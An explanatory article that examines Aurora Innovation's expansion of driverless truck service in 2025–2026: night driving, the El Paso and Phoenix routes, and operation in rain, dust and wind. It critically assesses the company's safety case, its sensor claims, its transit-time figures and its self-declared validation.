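# Aurora Innovation's driverless truck expansion of 2025: Fort Worth, El Paso, Phoenix, night and rain

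## The Dallas–Houston launch, the safety case and the plan for 2025

Aurora Innovation is a Pittsburgh company that develops self-driving technology, mainly for heavy trucks. On April 27, 2025, it began regular freight runs between Dallas and Houston in a truck with nobody at the wheel. When Aurora (2025) announced the service on May 1, it said it was the first company to run heavy self-driving trucks commercially on public roads. At first, the service used one truck on this one route and ran only by day in clear weather. By February 2026, Aurora had announced that it was expanding the service to night driving, to El Paso and Phoenix, and to rain, fog and heavy wind.

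The Aurora Driver consists of the sensors, computer and software that drive the truck, which Aurora fits to vehicles from established manufacturers. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published about a month before the launch, explains how it works. Cameras detect signs, lane markings and the color of traffic lights. Radar works best in rain and fog. Lidar measures distance with laser light. Aurora makes its own long-range lidar, FirstLight, which also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding and, by the company's figures, can track objects more than 450 meters away. Software plans the truck's path. Aurora trains it on the behavior of expert human drivers but holds it to fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights.

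Aurora calls a run "driverless" when the system does all the driving and no person has the job of taking over, even if a "partner-requested observer" (Aurora, 2026) is aboard. Staff in a command center can see the truck's sensor feeds and send it guidance, for instance about an unusual road closure, but they cannot steer it. In supervised runs, a trained vehicle operator watches the road and can take the wheel. Aurora had hauled customers' freight with supervision for more than four years before the launch, over some three million miles. When it announced the driverless service, it had completed about 1,200 driverless miles.

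The first driverless customers were Uber Freight, a logistics company, and Hirschbach Motor Lines, a trucking company that carries refrigerated and other time-sensitive goods. In its *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), dated May 8, Aurora wrote that it was already scheduling two driverless trucks a day. The trucks could pull 53-foot dry vans and refrigerated trailers.

Aurora had planned to start earlier and with more trucks. In October 2023 its president, Ossa Fisher, told a trucking conference that the company would launch with about 20 trucks at the end of 2024 and expand to El Paso soon after, according to Transport Topics' *Autonomous Trucks Could Create Safer Roads, Better Jobs* (2023). A year later, in its *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024), Aurora moved the launch to April 2025 and planned to start with one truck and build up to ten. It needed more time to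 validate driving on surface streets and through some rarer kinds of roadworks, and to finish work on the truck's backup systems.

### How the safety case works

Those unfinished tasks were open items in Aurora's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The nuclear power, aviation and rail industries have long used safety cases. Aurora had promised not to run driverless trucks until it had closed the case for the Dallas–Houston route.

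The safety case starts from the claim that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) divides that claim among five principles. The vehicle must be *proficient*, meaning acceptably safe when everything works; *fail-safe*, meaning acceptably safe when a part breaks; and *resilient* against foreseeable misuse and events it cannot avoid, including cyberattacks. *Continuously improving* means that Aurora finds and corrects safety problems as they emerge. *Trustworthy* applies to the company as a whole and covers its safety culture, openness with regulators and use of outside reviewers.

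Aurora breaks each principle into narrower and narrower claims until a claim is specific enough for an employee to support it with a document. One such claim is that Aurora measures and analyzes safety indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Aurora says the evidence for a claim can include test results, peer reviews, audits and assessments. Some of the evidence is about the product and consists of specifications, test plans and test results. The rest is about the process and has to show that the people who produced the test results worked systematically and with enough independent review.

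Aurora uses the framework as a blueprint for a separate safety case for each vehicle, each use and each operating domain, which is the set of roads, hours, speeds and weather in which the system may drive. Nat Beuse, the company's chief safety officer, and a colleague describe how the case changes when the human leaves the cab (Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*). With an operator aboard, much of the argument depends on that person, and therefore on how Aurora hires, trains and monitors its operators. Without one, those claims drop out, and Aurora has to show, among other things, that the truck can respond to a fault by bringing itself to a reasonably safe stop. Three million supervised miles therefore could not close the driverless case on their own, because a person was aboard for all of them to catch failures.

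Tailoring also governs how Aurora adds routes. The company compares a new route with its existing ones and adds tests for whatever differs, an approach it described in its *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023). The whole expansion of 2025 depended on this approach, which spares Aurora from starting over with each route but works only as well as the company identifies the differences.

Aurora published its progress toward closing the Dallas–Houston safety case as a percentage called the Autonomy Readiness Measure, a weighted count of how complete the claims were. The measure does not estimate how often a truck would crash. It stood at 93% in mid-January 2024, according to slides by Beuse (2024) in *Autonomous Vehicles*, and reached 97% at the end of October. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports 99% at the end of January 2025. The measure reached 100% in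 April.

### Who judged the case

Aurora itself decided when its safety case was closed. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders signs off on every release. If a requirement passes its test, staff file the evidence and close the claim. If it fails, according to Aurora's safety report, the company can remove or reduce the risk, or the board can accept it. A closed case may therefore still contain risks the board has accepted, which the report does not list.

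No regulator had to approve the launch. The federal government has no standard for how well an automated driving system must drive, as Beuse and Lieu point out, and Texas, like most states, allows driverless vehicles. Aurora briefed federal and Texas agencies beforehand as a courtesy. Four days before the launch, Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) described companies in this field as essentially regulating themselves.

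Outside firms examined parts of the work. In 2024 the German testing company TÜV SÜD spent two months auditing Aurora's safety management system, which covers how the company handles hazards and who is responsible for them, and concluded that it went beyond industry guidance. Two specialists in truck-driver training, J. J. Keller and Roadmaster, assessed the Aurora Driver as they would a human driver. According to Aurora, they found that it met or exceeded the standard for a commercial license. Neither review was an audit of the driverless safety case itself. By contrast, Gatik, which hauls goods shorter distances between warehouses, hired an outside auditor to validate its own safety case, Axios reported.

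Beuse and Lieu argue that safety cases should not be compulsory, because companies would then fill them in to satisfy the rule and learn less from them. That worry is reasonable, but without a rule to enforce, the public has to rely on companies being open. The two also wrote that every company in the field should share its safety case, ideally in a full report setting out each claim with its evidence. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report*, which the company presents as a high-level guide, falls well short of that.

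### The operating domain

Aurora's safety report describes the operating domain the company expected "at launch and as we progress our technology in 2025". The domain covers highways, suburban roads and city streets in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph. It includes driving by day and night, in dense traffic, through construction zones and in light to medium rain, but excludes icy roads. The truck cruises at 65 mph to save fuel and goes up to 75 mph when it has to merge or overtake. For driverless runs at launch, Aurora set wind limits of 25 mph sustained and 35 mph in gusts. If the weather gets worse during a trip, the truck slows down or pulls off the road and alerts a remote specialist.

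This three-state domain is far larger than the single Texas route on which the first driverless trucks ran. In *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*, the trade outlet FreightWaves mistook the larger domain for that of the initial rollout.

Rain is the most confusing item on the list, because a few pages later Aurora writes that it plans to add driverless operation in bad weather during 2025. The list probably covers both supervised and driverless runs over the whole of 2025, with only the wind limits referring specifically to driverless runs at launch. At the head of the list, Aurora says it expects its vehicles to operate "in autonomy" under these conditions, a phrase the company uses whenever the system is driving, with or without an operator behind the wheel. Beuse and Lieu, for example, apply it to both. A truck could then drive itself through moderate rain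 with an operator aboard, while driverless trucks ran only in clear weather. This reading also explains why night is on the list although the service started in daylight only.

### The evidence in the safety report

Aurora tests the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. It relies mostly on simulation because the most dangerous situations are also the rarest. Engineers turn common road events directly into simulations, and vary the details of rare ones to get more tests from each. For events the trucks have never encountered, they build scenarios from a catalog of crash types compiled by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Beuse gives the example of a vehicle stopped in the truck's lane. Engineers move the vehicle, put cones on one or both sides, or change the curve of the road, then compare the truck's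 response with the minimum they expect.

Aurora uses track tests to collect data on situations its trucks have not encountered on the road. The trucks had never come across a person lying in the road, for instance, so the company staged such scenes on a track. On public roads, the most useful moments are when an operator takes over. Engineers can replay each one in simulation to see what the truck would have done if the operator had not intervened.

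Such replays also feed into a performance figure that Aurora gave its investors. Aurora reported that in the first quarter of 2025, 95% of the loads run on its launch software needed no on-site support, against a target of 90%. Across all software versions, the share was 88%. Under the company's definition, a mile counts as unsupported even if a person helped, as long as internal analysis, including simulation, later found that the truck had not needed the help. The figure measures commercial readiness more than safety, since a flat tire counts against a load just as a driving error would.

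The safety report mostly describes methods and gives no pass rates or thresholds. The exception is Aurora's study of fatal collisions involving tractor-trailers on the Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. There were 32, and the Aurora Driver could have been operating the vehicle that set off the crash in 29 of them, according to the 2023 shareholder letter. Engineers used the available data to simulate those 29 with the Aurora Driver in control, and Aurora says it would have prevented every one. The company also varied speeds and positions. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) reports consistently strong results from those variations but gives no numbers.

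A perfect score on real fatal crashes is a good sign, but the choice of cases limits what it can prove. The truck initiated all of these crashes, so the study tests whether the Aurora Driver would have repeated a human driver's mistake. It cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, and it leaves out crashes that somebody else causes. Aurora picked the cases, built the simulations and judged the outcomes. It gives no breakdown by hour or weather, so readers cannot tell how many of the 29 crashes happened in daylight and clear weather, the only conditions in which its first driverless trucks ran. The result dates from 2023. Aurora's 2025 report repeats it in nearly the same words and does not make clear whether the company ran the study again on the software it launched with.

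All 29 crashes also come from one highway corridor. For the next route, Fort Worth to El Paso, Beuse says only that similar virtual tests had gone as well.

### The roadmap

In October 2024, well before its first driverless load, Aurora said it would start supervised hauls between Fort Worth and Phoenix in the first half of 2025 and go driverless there later in the year. The route appealed to Aurora because of its length. The trip is more than 1,000 miles and takes at least 15 hours, while federal rules allow a truck driver 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour rest. Aurora estimated that a system that needs no rest could halve a single driver's transit time. The company also had some reason to think the road would be manageable. It had mapped the El Paso to Phoenix stretch in two weeks, and on the first supervised round trip the operators had to take over only at a border patrol station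 and in some complex construction zones.

In the February 2025 letter, Aurora planned four additions for the second half of the year: night driving, rain, driverless runs between Fort Worth and El Paso, and an extension from there to Phoenix. It also wanted tens of trucks on the road by the end of the year. The launch announcement of May 1 set the end of 2025 as the date for both El Paso and Phoenix. A week later Aurora confirmed the second half of 2025 for all four items and added a fifth, heavy wind. It promised driverless operations on the two routes, but for night, rain and wind it promised to validate the system. Aurora runs that validation itself and can declare it complete.

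## Night driving and the Fort Worth to El Paso route

Aurora introduced night driving before its other planned additions. Driverless night runs began on July 27, 2025, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Driverless Truck Runs Between Dallas and Houston* (2025), and Aurora (2025) announced them three days later. The runs covered only the Dallas–Houston route, and rain still stopped the driverless service.

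Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) described the start of night driving as "earlier than anticipated". The company's roadmap had promised night validation in the second half of 2025, and night driving began four weeks into that period. However, the roadmap gave no exact date that Aurora could have beaten.

When Aurora's driverless trucks ran only in the daytime, each could operate for only about eight hours a day, chief financial officer David Maday told analysts in the company's *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). That was enough for one round trip of about 400 miles, if it did not rain. Driving at night allowed a second round trip. It was also necessary for the El Paso route, which takes ten hours.

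### How FirstLight works in the dark

Cameras depend on headlights and other available light, while lidar emits its own. A conventional lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and times their echoes. Aurora's FirstLight lidar instead sends out a continuous beam whose frequency keeps changing, a method called frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW). By the time an echo returns, the outgoing beam has a different frequency, and the sensor calculates distance from the difference. If the object is moving toward or away from the truck, the echo's frequency also shifts, much as a siren's pitch changes when an ambulance passes. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) explains that FirstLight uses this Doppler effect to measure speed directly. A pulsed lidar usually has to infer speed from several successive positions.

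FMCW lidar also detects faint echoes well. The sensor compares incoming light with its own beam, so it can tell an echo from sunlight, oncoming headlights or another vehicle's lidar. Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025), a post about the night service, describes FirstLight's range of more than 450 meters as nearly twice that of conventional lidar. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, according to Aurora and other developers, a continuous beam also makes pedestrians in dark clothing easier to detect, but the magazine calls the longer range theoretical.

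A lidar's range depends on how much light the object reflects, so it can detect a road sign from much farther away than a person in a black coat. Aurora does not specify what kind of object FirstLight can detect at 450 meters. In the company's demonstration video, *Detecting a pedestrian at night*, the truck detects a person on the shoulder from over 300 meters away and changes lanes to leave room. The text beside the video gives the lidar's range as "potentially" over 450 meters.

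### The 11-second claim

In its July announcement, Aurora claimed that the system can identify pedestrians, vehicles and debris in the dark up to 11 seconds sooner than a human driver. *The road never sleeps*, published eight days later, put the lead at nine seconds. Aurora did not publish the calculation behind either number, but it can be reconstructed. At its cruising speed of 65 mph, the truck travels 29 meters per second and covers 450 meters in about 15.5 seconds. A lead of 11 seconds leaves the human 4.5 seconds, so the human must first see the object from about 130 meters away. A lead of nine seconds raises that distance to about 190 meters. Aurora probably used 65 mph, because the same speed fits its claim that the next FirstLight, with a range of 1,000 meters, will give the truck more than 34 seconds to plan.

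According to the truck-driver manual in the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *2.11 Driving at Night*, drivers can see about 250 feet ahead at night with low beams and 350 to 500 feet with high beams. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Enhanced Night Visibility Series, Volume III* (2005), 30 people drove a test road on clear nights with 12 headlamp and night-vision systems. The table compares the manual's distances with the study's averages for ordinary halogen low beams.

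| Human driver | Sight distance | Time to reach the object at 65 mph | Lead of a system that detects it at 450 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low beams, manual | 76 m | 2.6 s | 12.9 s |
| High beams, manual | 107–152 m | 3.7–5.2 s | 10.3–11.8 s |
| Low beams, study: driver recognizes the object | 159 m | 5.5 s | 10.0 s |
| Low beams, study: driver notices something | 184 m | 6.3 s | 9.2 s |

Eleven seconds is a fair estimate of the lead over a driver using high beams, and nine seconds is close to the lead over the average driver in the study. If anything, the study overstates how well people see when driving at night, because the volunteers knew they were looking for objects, some of the pedestrians wore white, and the researchers thought their headlamp aim had probably lengthened the distances for low beams. Aurora's assumptions about human eyesight are therefore reasonable.

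The 450-meter figure is harder to accept because it is a maximum, while the human distances are typical. With the 300 meters from Aurora's own video, the lead over a person who sees 130 to 184 meters ahead shrinks to four to six seconds, still a big advantage. By the manual's figures, a driver on low beams at 65 mph reaches an object less than three seconds after it enters the light, which is too little time to stop a loaded truck. According to the manual, drivers should therefore slow down enough to stop within the distance they can see.

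Detecting an object early only helps if the truck then identifies it and responds correctly. Aurora's co-founder and chief executive, Chris Urmson, gave analysts the example of a person lying in the road. This was one of the last situations the Aurora Driver could handle in daytime driving, and Urmson called it "incrementally more challenging at night". A person lying down is also a much smaller lidar target than one standing on the shoulder. Aurora has not published the distance at which its trucks detect a person lying down.

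### Fatal crashes at night

Aurora also argues that self-driving trucks could make night driving safer. It says a "disproportionate" 37% of fatal crashes involving large trucks happen at night, and blames poor visibility and tired drivers. Slashdot traces the number to a 2021 report by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking. FMCSA gave the same share in an earlier fact sheet based on 2014 data.

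The agency counts 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. as night. That is half the day, so night's 37% share of fatal crashes is disproportionate only in relation to traffic. Trucks drive fewer miles at night, as Slashdot notes, but neither Slashdot nor Aurora gives the share of miles driven then, which is needed to calculate how much riskier each mile is. A better sign of danger is that the same hours had only 19% of the crashes that caused injuries but no deaths, so a crash bad enough to hurt somebody was more likely to be fatal at night.

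The 37% figure is not enough to establish why those crashes happened. Poor visibility and fatigue surely contribute, but the Georgia manual also warns of drunk drivers, and a truck with excellent sensors may still be unable to avoid one. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), truck occupants were 17% of the 5,340 people who died in large-truck crashes in 2024, and occupants of cars and other passenger vehicles were 62%. Fault can't be determined from those shares, and neither can the number of deaths a better truck driver would have prevented. The 37% also covers every kind of road, while Aurora's trucks do most of their driving on interstates. Only a quarter of fatal large-truck crashes in 2011 happened on interstates, according to an older count from FMCSA.

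### Testing for the night

*The road never sleeps* provides the fullest evidence about the Aurora Driver itself. Between the start of 2023 and the summer of 2025, Aurora's trucks hauled more than 3,000 loads over 700,000 miles at night, all with an operator aboard. Those miles were about a fifth of the company's commercial total up to then, and averaged some 230 per load, roughly one trip between Dallas and Houston. The trucks therefore had plenty of practice in the dark before July. Aurora does not disclose how often the operators took over at night, or how many of those takeovers prevented a crash. Those figures would be better evidence of safety than the mileage.

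Aurora also used public data to re-create in simulation several collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route. It then varied details such as the time of day and the speeds and sizes of the vehicles. This resembles its 2023 study of fatal crashes, but this time Aurora didn't report the number of crashes or how many the Aurora Driver would have prevented. It also didn't say how many of the original crashes happened after dark. Because it varied the time of day, some of its night tests may have been based on daytime crashes.

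When night driving began, Aurora told investors only that validation was complete. It had published a readiness percentage for the launch, but it published neither a percentage for night driving nor the thresholds the system had to meet.

In July Aurora started Aurora Driver Live, a YouTube livestream of its driverless trucks, and by late October people had spent more than 6,000 hours watching it. Few companies would risk showing their product live, and a truck that drove badly in ordinary traffic would soon embarrass Aurora. But a viewer could watch for months without seeing how the trucks respond to a rare hazard, such as a person lying in the road.

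### Fort Worth to El Paso

Aurora's second driverless route opened about three months after the first night runs. Aurora wrote in its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, dated October 28, 2025, that it had begun driverless runs from Fort Worth to El Paso the week before. The 600-mile trip takes about ten hours. A human driver can barely complete it in one legal shift, which allows 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, so a traffic jam and a slow loading dock can push the delivery into the next day. Aurora says carriers find the route hard to staff.

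The new service ran only westbound. In July Aurora had expected driverless operations "between" the two cities by the end of the year, so it opened the route about two months early but without the return trip, which had to wait for a later software release. One reason for the wait may be a Border Patrol station on the route. Urmson had told analysts in July that the trucks already handled the station autonomously but that Aurora still had to validate this. Such stations usually stop traffic coming from the border, so a westbound truck would not have to go through it.

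Hirschbach, one of the first driverless customers on the Dallas–Houston route, was also among the first on the Fort Worth–El Paso route. Aurora wrote that two more carriers had joined. One was evidently Russell Transport, which Aurora (2025) named in its announcement. Aurora described the other only as one of the leading carriers in the country. McLeod Software is Aurora's partner in reaching the more than 1,200 carriers and private fleets that buy McLeod's transportation management software, but Trucking Dive (2025) lists it as a third customer. Russell is one of McLeod's customers, which may explain the mix-up. The same article puts the start of night driving in August instead of July.

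Working with customers also exposed a gap in Aurora's planning. Some trailers have "super single" tires, one wide tire in place of the usual pair. When Aurora asked customers before the launch, they said these tires did not matter much. They did matter once the trucks were hauling freight, because Aurora had to make sure the Aurora Driver could detect a blowout and respond to it. By October it had validated trailers with these tires. Aurora needs to spot differences like this when it expands.

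### Dust storms

The biggest new hazard on the road to El Paso was dust. A dust storm can cut visibility on a highway to almost nothing within seconds. Human truck drivers do not always stop in time, and Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine, reports that trucks in Arizona have driven into dust and hit cars from behind. A study of a 100-mile stretch of Interstate 10 there found that 43 of about 80 crashes happened within the same half mile.

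To react in time, the truck first has to detect that its sensors are picking up less. Its software constantly checks the range and quality of the data from each sensor, according to Aurora's *Capability spotlight stormy weather*. Dust scatters the visible light that cameras need and, to some extent, the infrared light of a lidar. Radar waves are thousands of times longer than either and get through dust more easily, so the system relies more on radar as the cameras' view of the road worsens.

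The truck also slows down in dust so that it can stop within the distance it can see, which is the rule the Georgia manual gives for driving with headlights. If visibility falls below a set limit, the truck takes an exit or pulls onto the shoulder. It contacts the command center and can wait there until the storm has passed. Aurora has not published the limit or how far the truck must be able to see to keep going at full speed.

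Aurora writes that it validated the truck's behavior in dust storms, which includes stopping when the dust is too thick to drive through. That is sensible, but stopping has its own dangers. Arizona advises people who pull over in dust to switch off their lights, because drivers behind them may follow the lights and run into them. Aurora had just received federal permission to mark a stopped truck with flashing lights on the cab instead of reflective triangles on the road. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025) describes this as a three-month waiver that Aurora can renew. The flashing lights make sense in clear air, but in its descriptions of what the truck does in dust, Aurora doesn't say whether the truck would use them.

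Aurora's one published example of a dust storm comes from just outside Midland, Texas, about halfway along the route. In the *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Urmson told analysts that radar and FirstLight had seen through the dense dust there at twice the range of the cameras alone. Aurora gave no distances, so it is hard to know how much that helped. If the cameras had a range of 50 meters, the other sensors would have had a range of 100, which a truck at 65 mph covers in about three and a half seconds. Aurora also did not say whether the truck slowed down or pulled over, or whether it was driverless at the time.

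Itay Michaeli, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, asked how much lidar and radar had each contributed. Urmson replied that the two complement each other and that the software combines their data, but he gave no split. The split matters because the FirstLight lidar is Aurora's own technology, while other companies can buy good radar. In *Seeing with superhuman clarity*, published three months later, Aurora explains that the system gives more weight to radar when dust obscures its view. The system therefore probably relied heavily on radar near Midland, and FirstLight's advantage may be smaller in dust than in clear night air.

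### The evidence for El Paso

*Seeing with superhuman clarity* describes a case outside El Paso in which a burned-out trailer was blocking part of the truck's lane. The Aurora Driver's main perception software recognizes familiar objects such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A second program, the Remainder Explainer, processes the sensor data that the first cannot account for. It scores each unknown object by its size, likely material and movement, so that the truck avoids a cinder block but does not swerve for a plastic bag. According to Aurora, the system had not been trained on such a trailer, but gave it a high score and drove around it. The case is more convincing than a staged test, but Aurora chose it and does not report how often the program misses an object or brakes for something harmless.

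The same article describes tests in which engineers simulate the loss of one or more sensors or a whole computer. These tests are especially relevant to dust, because a truck that has lost part of its view must still find a safe place to stop. Aurora again gives no results. It does not say how many supervised miles the trucks drove between Fort Worth and El Paso before the launch, how many dust storms they met, or how many simulated dust storm tests they had to pass.

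On the October call, Urmson also said that a safety specialist and a veteran driver from the trucking company Werner had come to Texas to assess the Aurora Driver. Aurora showed their favorable reactions in a video. An experienced truck driver's opinion is useful, but Werner was already an Aurora customer, and Aurora did not say what the two had looked for.

Under Aurora's framework, the safety case also had to cover the new route. Presumably it did, but neither the October announcement nor the shareholder letter mentions a safety case for El Paso. The announcement uses the phrase "closed safety case" once, about a new fleet of International trucks that Aurora planned to run driverless in 2026.

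## Phoenix, rain, fog and wind

When Aurora opened its westbound route to El Paso in October 2025, it had yet to deliver the return trip, the extension to Phoenix, and driverless operation in rain and heavy wind. In July it had expected to deliver all of these by the end of the year. On its October earnings call, Aurora grouped them into a single software release planned for January 2026. Aurora (2026) announced the release on February 11, six weeks after the original deadline, and added fog, which the roadmap had not listed separately. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora wrote that the new lanes had come "as planned", which is true only of the October plan.

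### The Phoenix lane

Aurora opened its Phoenix terminal in June 2025. It built little there because it wanted the site to resemble the customer facilities it hoped to serve later. Werner and Hirschbach began sending freight between Fort Worth and Phoenix with an operator aboard, and some of Hirschbach's loads traveled Aurora's whole network, from Houston through Dallas and El Paso to Phoenix. In its July announcement, Aurora (2025) called these trips "autonomous hauls", a term it also uses for supervised runs. The law firm Husch Blackwell then described Phoenix as a newly opened autonomous lane, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a driverless one.

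The February release validated three one-way trips for driverless trucks: El Paso to Fort Worth, El Paso to Phoenix, and Phoenix to El Paso. Together with the existing route from Fort Worth to El Paso, they form a lane of about 1,000 miles in each direction. Aurora did not explain why the trip from El Paso to Fort Worth had taken longer to validate than the westbound one, and its announcement does not mention the Border Patrol station.

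The date of the first driverless run to Phoenix is harder to establish. Aurora announced that driverless runs had begun for Dallas–Houston, night driving and El Paso, but for Phoenix it announced that it had "validated" driverless operations, meaning that the trucks were cleared to run, and named Hirschbach as an early customer. The technology site TechSpot and a local television station reported that the trucks were already running. The station's report, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless semi-trucks begin 1,000-mile runs between Phoenix and Texas*, dates the start to "this month", probably February. The Arizona Technology Council, a trade association, wrote only of plans to run trucks there, and according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026), Aurora "will triple" its network. The first run therefore probably took place in February 2026, but Aurora's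 announcement gives no date. Validation alone would not have met the roadmap's promise of driverless operations to Phoenix in 2025.

Aurora announced that it had tripled its driverless network to ten routes. It counted each direction separately on five connections: from Dallas to Houston and to Laredo, from Fort Worth to El Paso and to Phoenix, and from El Paso to Phoenix. Before the release there were three routes, Dallas–Houston in both directions and Fort Worth to El Paso westbound only. The new total counts some highway twice, because a truck from Fort Worth to Phoenix drives the Fort Worth–El Paso and El Paso–Phoenix routes end to end. It also includes Laredo, on the Mexican border, where Aurora had only just begun supervised runs. Aurora validated driverless operation there at the end of March, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

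Miles of road are a fairer measure. If each stretch counts once per direction, the February release expanded the validated network from about 1,000 miles to about 2,400, and Laredo brought it to more than 3,200. The network did triple, but about seven weeks after Aurora said it had. By May, Aurora was counting 12 routes, again including two between Dallas and Oklahoma City where trucks still had an operator aboard.

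Aurora says it ran more than four million tests before it cleared the release. Most were presumably simulations. The company does not say how many the system had to pass, or how many involved Phoenix or bad weather. Neither the announcement nor the shareholder letter mentions a closed safety case for Phoenix or bad weather.

Aurora says it can now add routes quickly because the Aurora Driver has nearly all the driving skills it needs for the southern United States, so most of the remaining work is mapping. After an employee has driven a new road once, software can draft most of the map. Validation for Phoenix came about eight months after the terminal opened, while Laredo took six weeks from the first supervised run. In the *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Aurora described adding Laredo as a "very, very light lift".

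This is plausible, because US interstates are built to similar standards and Aurora's approach is to test only what differs. But the Laredo route also passes through the San Antonio, Austin and Waco areas, and Aurora has not published a list of the differences it found there. Six weeks could mean that there were few differences or that Aurora did not search thoroughly.

### Transit time

Aurora claims that its trucks can cut transit times between Fort Worth and Phoenix "nearly in half", a little less than its earlier estimate. At the Aurora Driver's cruising speed of 65 mph, 1,000 miles takes about 15.4 hours. A lone human driver at the same speed would need 25.9 hours, because he or she also has to take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving and a 10-hour rest after eleven. The Aurora Driver therefore saves 10.5 hours, or about 41%.

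Aurora's truck would cut the trip time in half only if the human driver took almost 31 hours, which would require five more hours of delays that did not also hold up Aurora's truck. Meals and the search for overnight parking could account for some of that time. But a human may drive faster than 65 mph, and at 70 mph the time saved falls to 38%. TechSpot lists the same federal rules but still repeats the claim that the driverless trip takes about half as long.

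Aurora compares its driverless trucks with a solo driver. Two drivers taking turns can already make the trip without a 10-hour stop, so compared with a team, the savings would be mainly in wages.

The Aurora Driver's 15.4 hours also exclude any stops. In May 2026 Aurora had only recently begun testing how its trucks handle weigh stations and refueling at truck stops, with an operator aboard. On its July call, Aurora (2026) said it was still piloting refueling, with truck-stop staff filling the tank after the truck had driven itself to the pump. It is unclear how driverless trucks on the Phoenix lane handled weigh stations and refueling in the meantime, though they may have refueled at Aurora's own terminals.

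The observer in the cab may also add time to the trip. Overdrive asked whether the hours-of-service limit would apply to that person (*Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*, 2026). An Aurora spokesperson said that, for now, trucks on the route would carry an observer and comply with the hours-of-service rules. But the article also quotes a spokesperson as saying that observers are exempt from the 11-hour driving limit because they do not drive. If that limit did apply, a truck with one observer would save almost no time. Observers do fall under the rules for time on duty, and Aurora gives them lunch and bathroom breaks.

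John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors, told Overdrive that the limits would not apply to an observer who has no interaction with the vehicle. They would apply to a safety driver who might have to take over. So the observer probably delays the truck only by some short breaks. With an hour of stops, the saving would be about 37%. Aurora could also change observers in El Paso, ten hours into the trip, though it has not said whether it does.

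The biggest omission may be the two ends of the trip. "You can't get to where we got to go most of the time," truck driver John Dixon told FOX 10 Phoenix, referring to places away from the interstate. Aurora's trucks drive on city streets, but its driverless service ran between its own terminals. In February its deliveries to and from customers' sites, including a large carrier's facility in Phoenix, were still supervised. A load on the driverless service therefore needed one human driver to bring the trailer to the first terminal and another to collect it from the second, while a human driver who takes a load all the way avoids both handovers.

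Saving around ten hours would still be valuable. Eric Ramirez, who owns a car-hauling company, told the station that the drivers' mandatory rest "kind of does hurt us". A truck that doesn't have to stop for a driver's rest can also start its next trip about ten hours sooner.

### What rain and wind do to a truck

Water on a camera lens blurs the picture and makes bright lights look larger than they are. An image in Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023) shows an oncoming truck's headlights reflected so that they appear on the grass between the roadways. Lidar light bounces off raindrops in the air, and the echoes can look like a cloud around the truck. The software has to ignore that cloud without also ignoring a car inside it. Radar is less affected by rain, as it is by dust.

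The Aurora Driver monitors its sensors in rain as it does in dust. When a lens is dirty or wet, nozzles clean it in a fraction of a second with high-pressure air and washer fluid. If cleaning is not enough, the truck slows down or stops, as it does in a dust storm.

Cleaning helps only with water on the lens. Rain and especially fog in the air still obscure a clean camera's view, so in those conditions the truck depends on radar and on driving more slowly.

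Rain also makes the road slippery. A truck's braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed and inversely proportional to the grip of its tires. If water reduces grip by a third, a truck at 65 mph needs 50% more distance to brake to a stop. It would have to slow to about 53 mph to stop in the same distance as on a dry road. Deeper water can lift the tires off the road, and then steering and braking have little effect.

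Aurora's *Delivering a commercial service year-round* shows the truck in heavy rain with its cleaning jets running. Aurora says the truck drives more slowly on slippery roads and leaves more room for other vehicles, which is the right response. The company gives no date for the video and does not say whether an operator was aboard.

Wind makes a truck harder to control. A 53-foot trailer has a large flat side, and the force on it rises with the square of the wind speed. A 50 mph gust pushes about twice as hard as one at 35 mph, the limit Aurora set for driverless runs at launch. Better sensors don't help much, because the truck still has to steer against the gust, slow down or stay parked.

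### From driving well to validation

Aurora's trucks seem to have driven well in rain long before the company let them do it without an operator. On Aurora's July 2025 earnings call, Oppenheimer analyst Colin Rusch asked how the work on rain and wind was going. Urmson replied that anyone who rode in the truck on a rainy day would "ask us why we haven't launched it yet". He said the trucks handled rain well, but Aurora still had to validate this thoroughly and fix any problems it found. The validation lasted until the release Aurora announced in February, more than six months later.

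The remark is promotional, but the distinction behind it is sound. A passenger on one wet trip, like a viewer of the livestream, would almost certainly not see the truck face a rare emergency, such as a camera failing just as a car ahead spins.

Urmson also said he wanted the trucks to be good enough that he would put his own family on the road around them. That standard rests on his personal confidence, which outsiders cannot check. Aurora has not published what it tested between July and February, what it had to fix, or how much the system improved. However, its willingness to miss the 2025 deadline suggests that the validation was more than a formality.

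### How much bad weather still stops the trucks

Aurora says bad weather of all types constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. It does not define "constrained". Overdrive took this to mean the weather had sidelined the fleet, but Aurora may also be counting trips it delayed or cut short.

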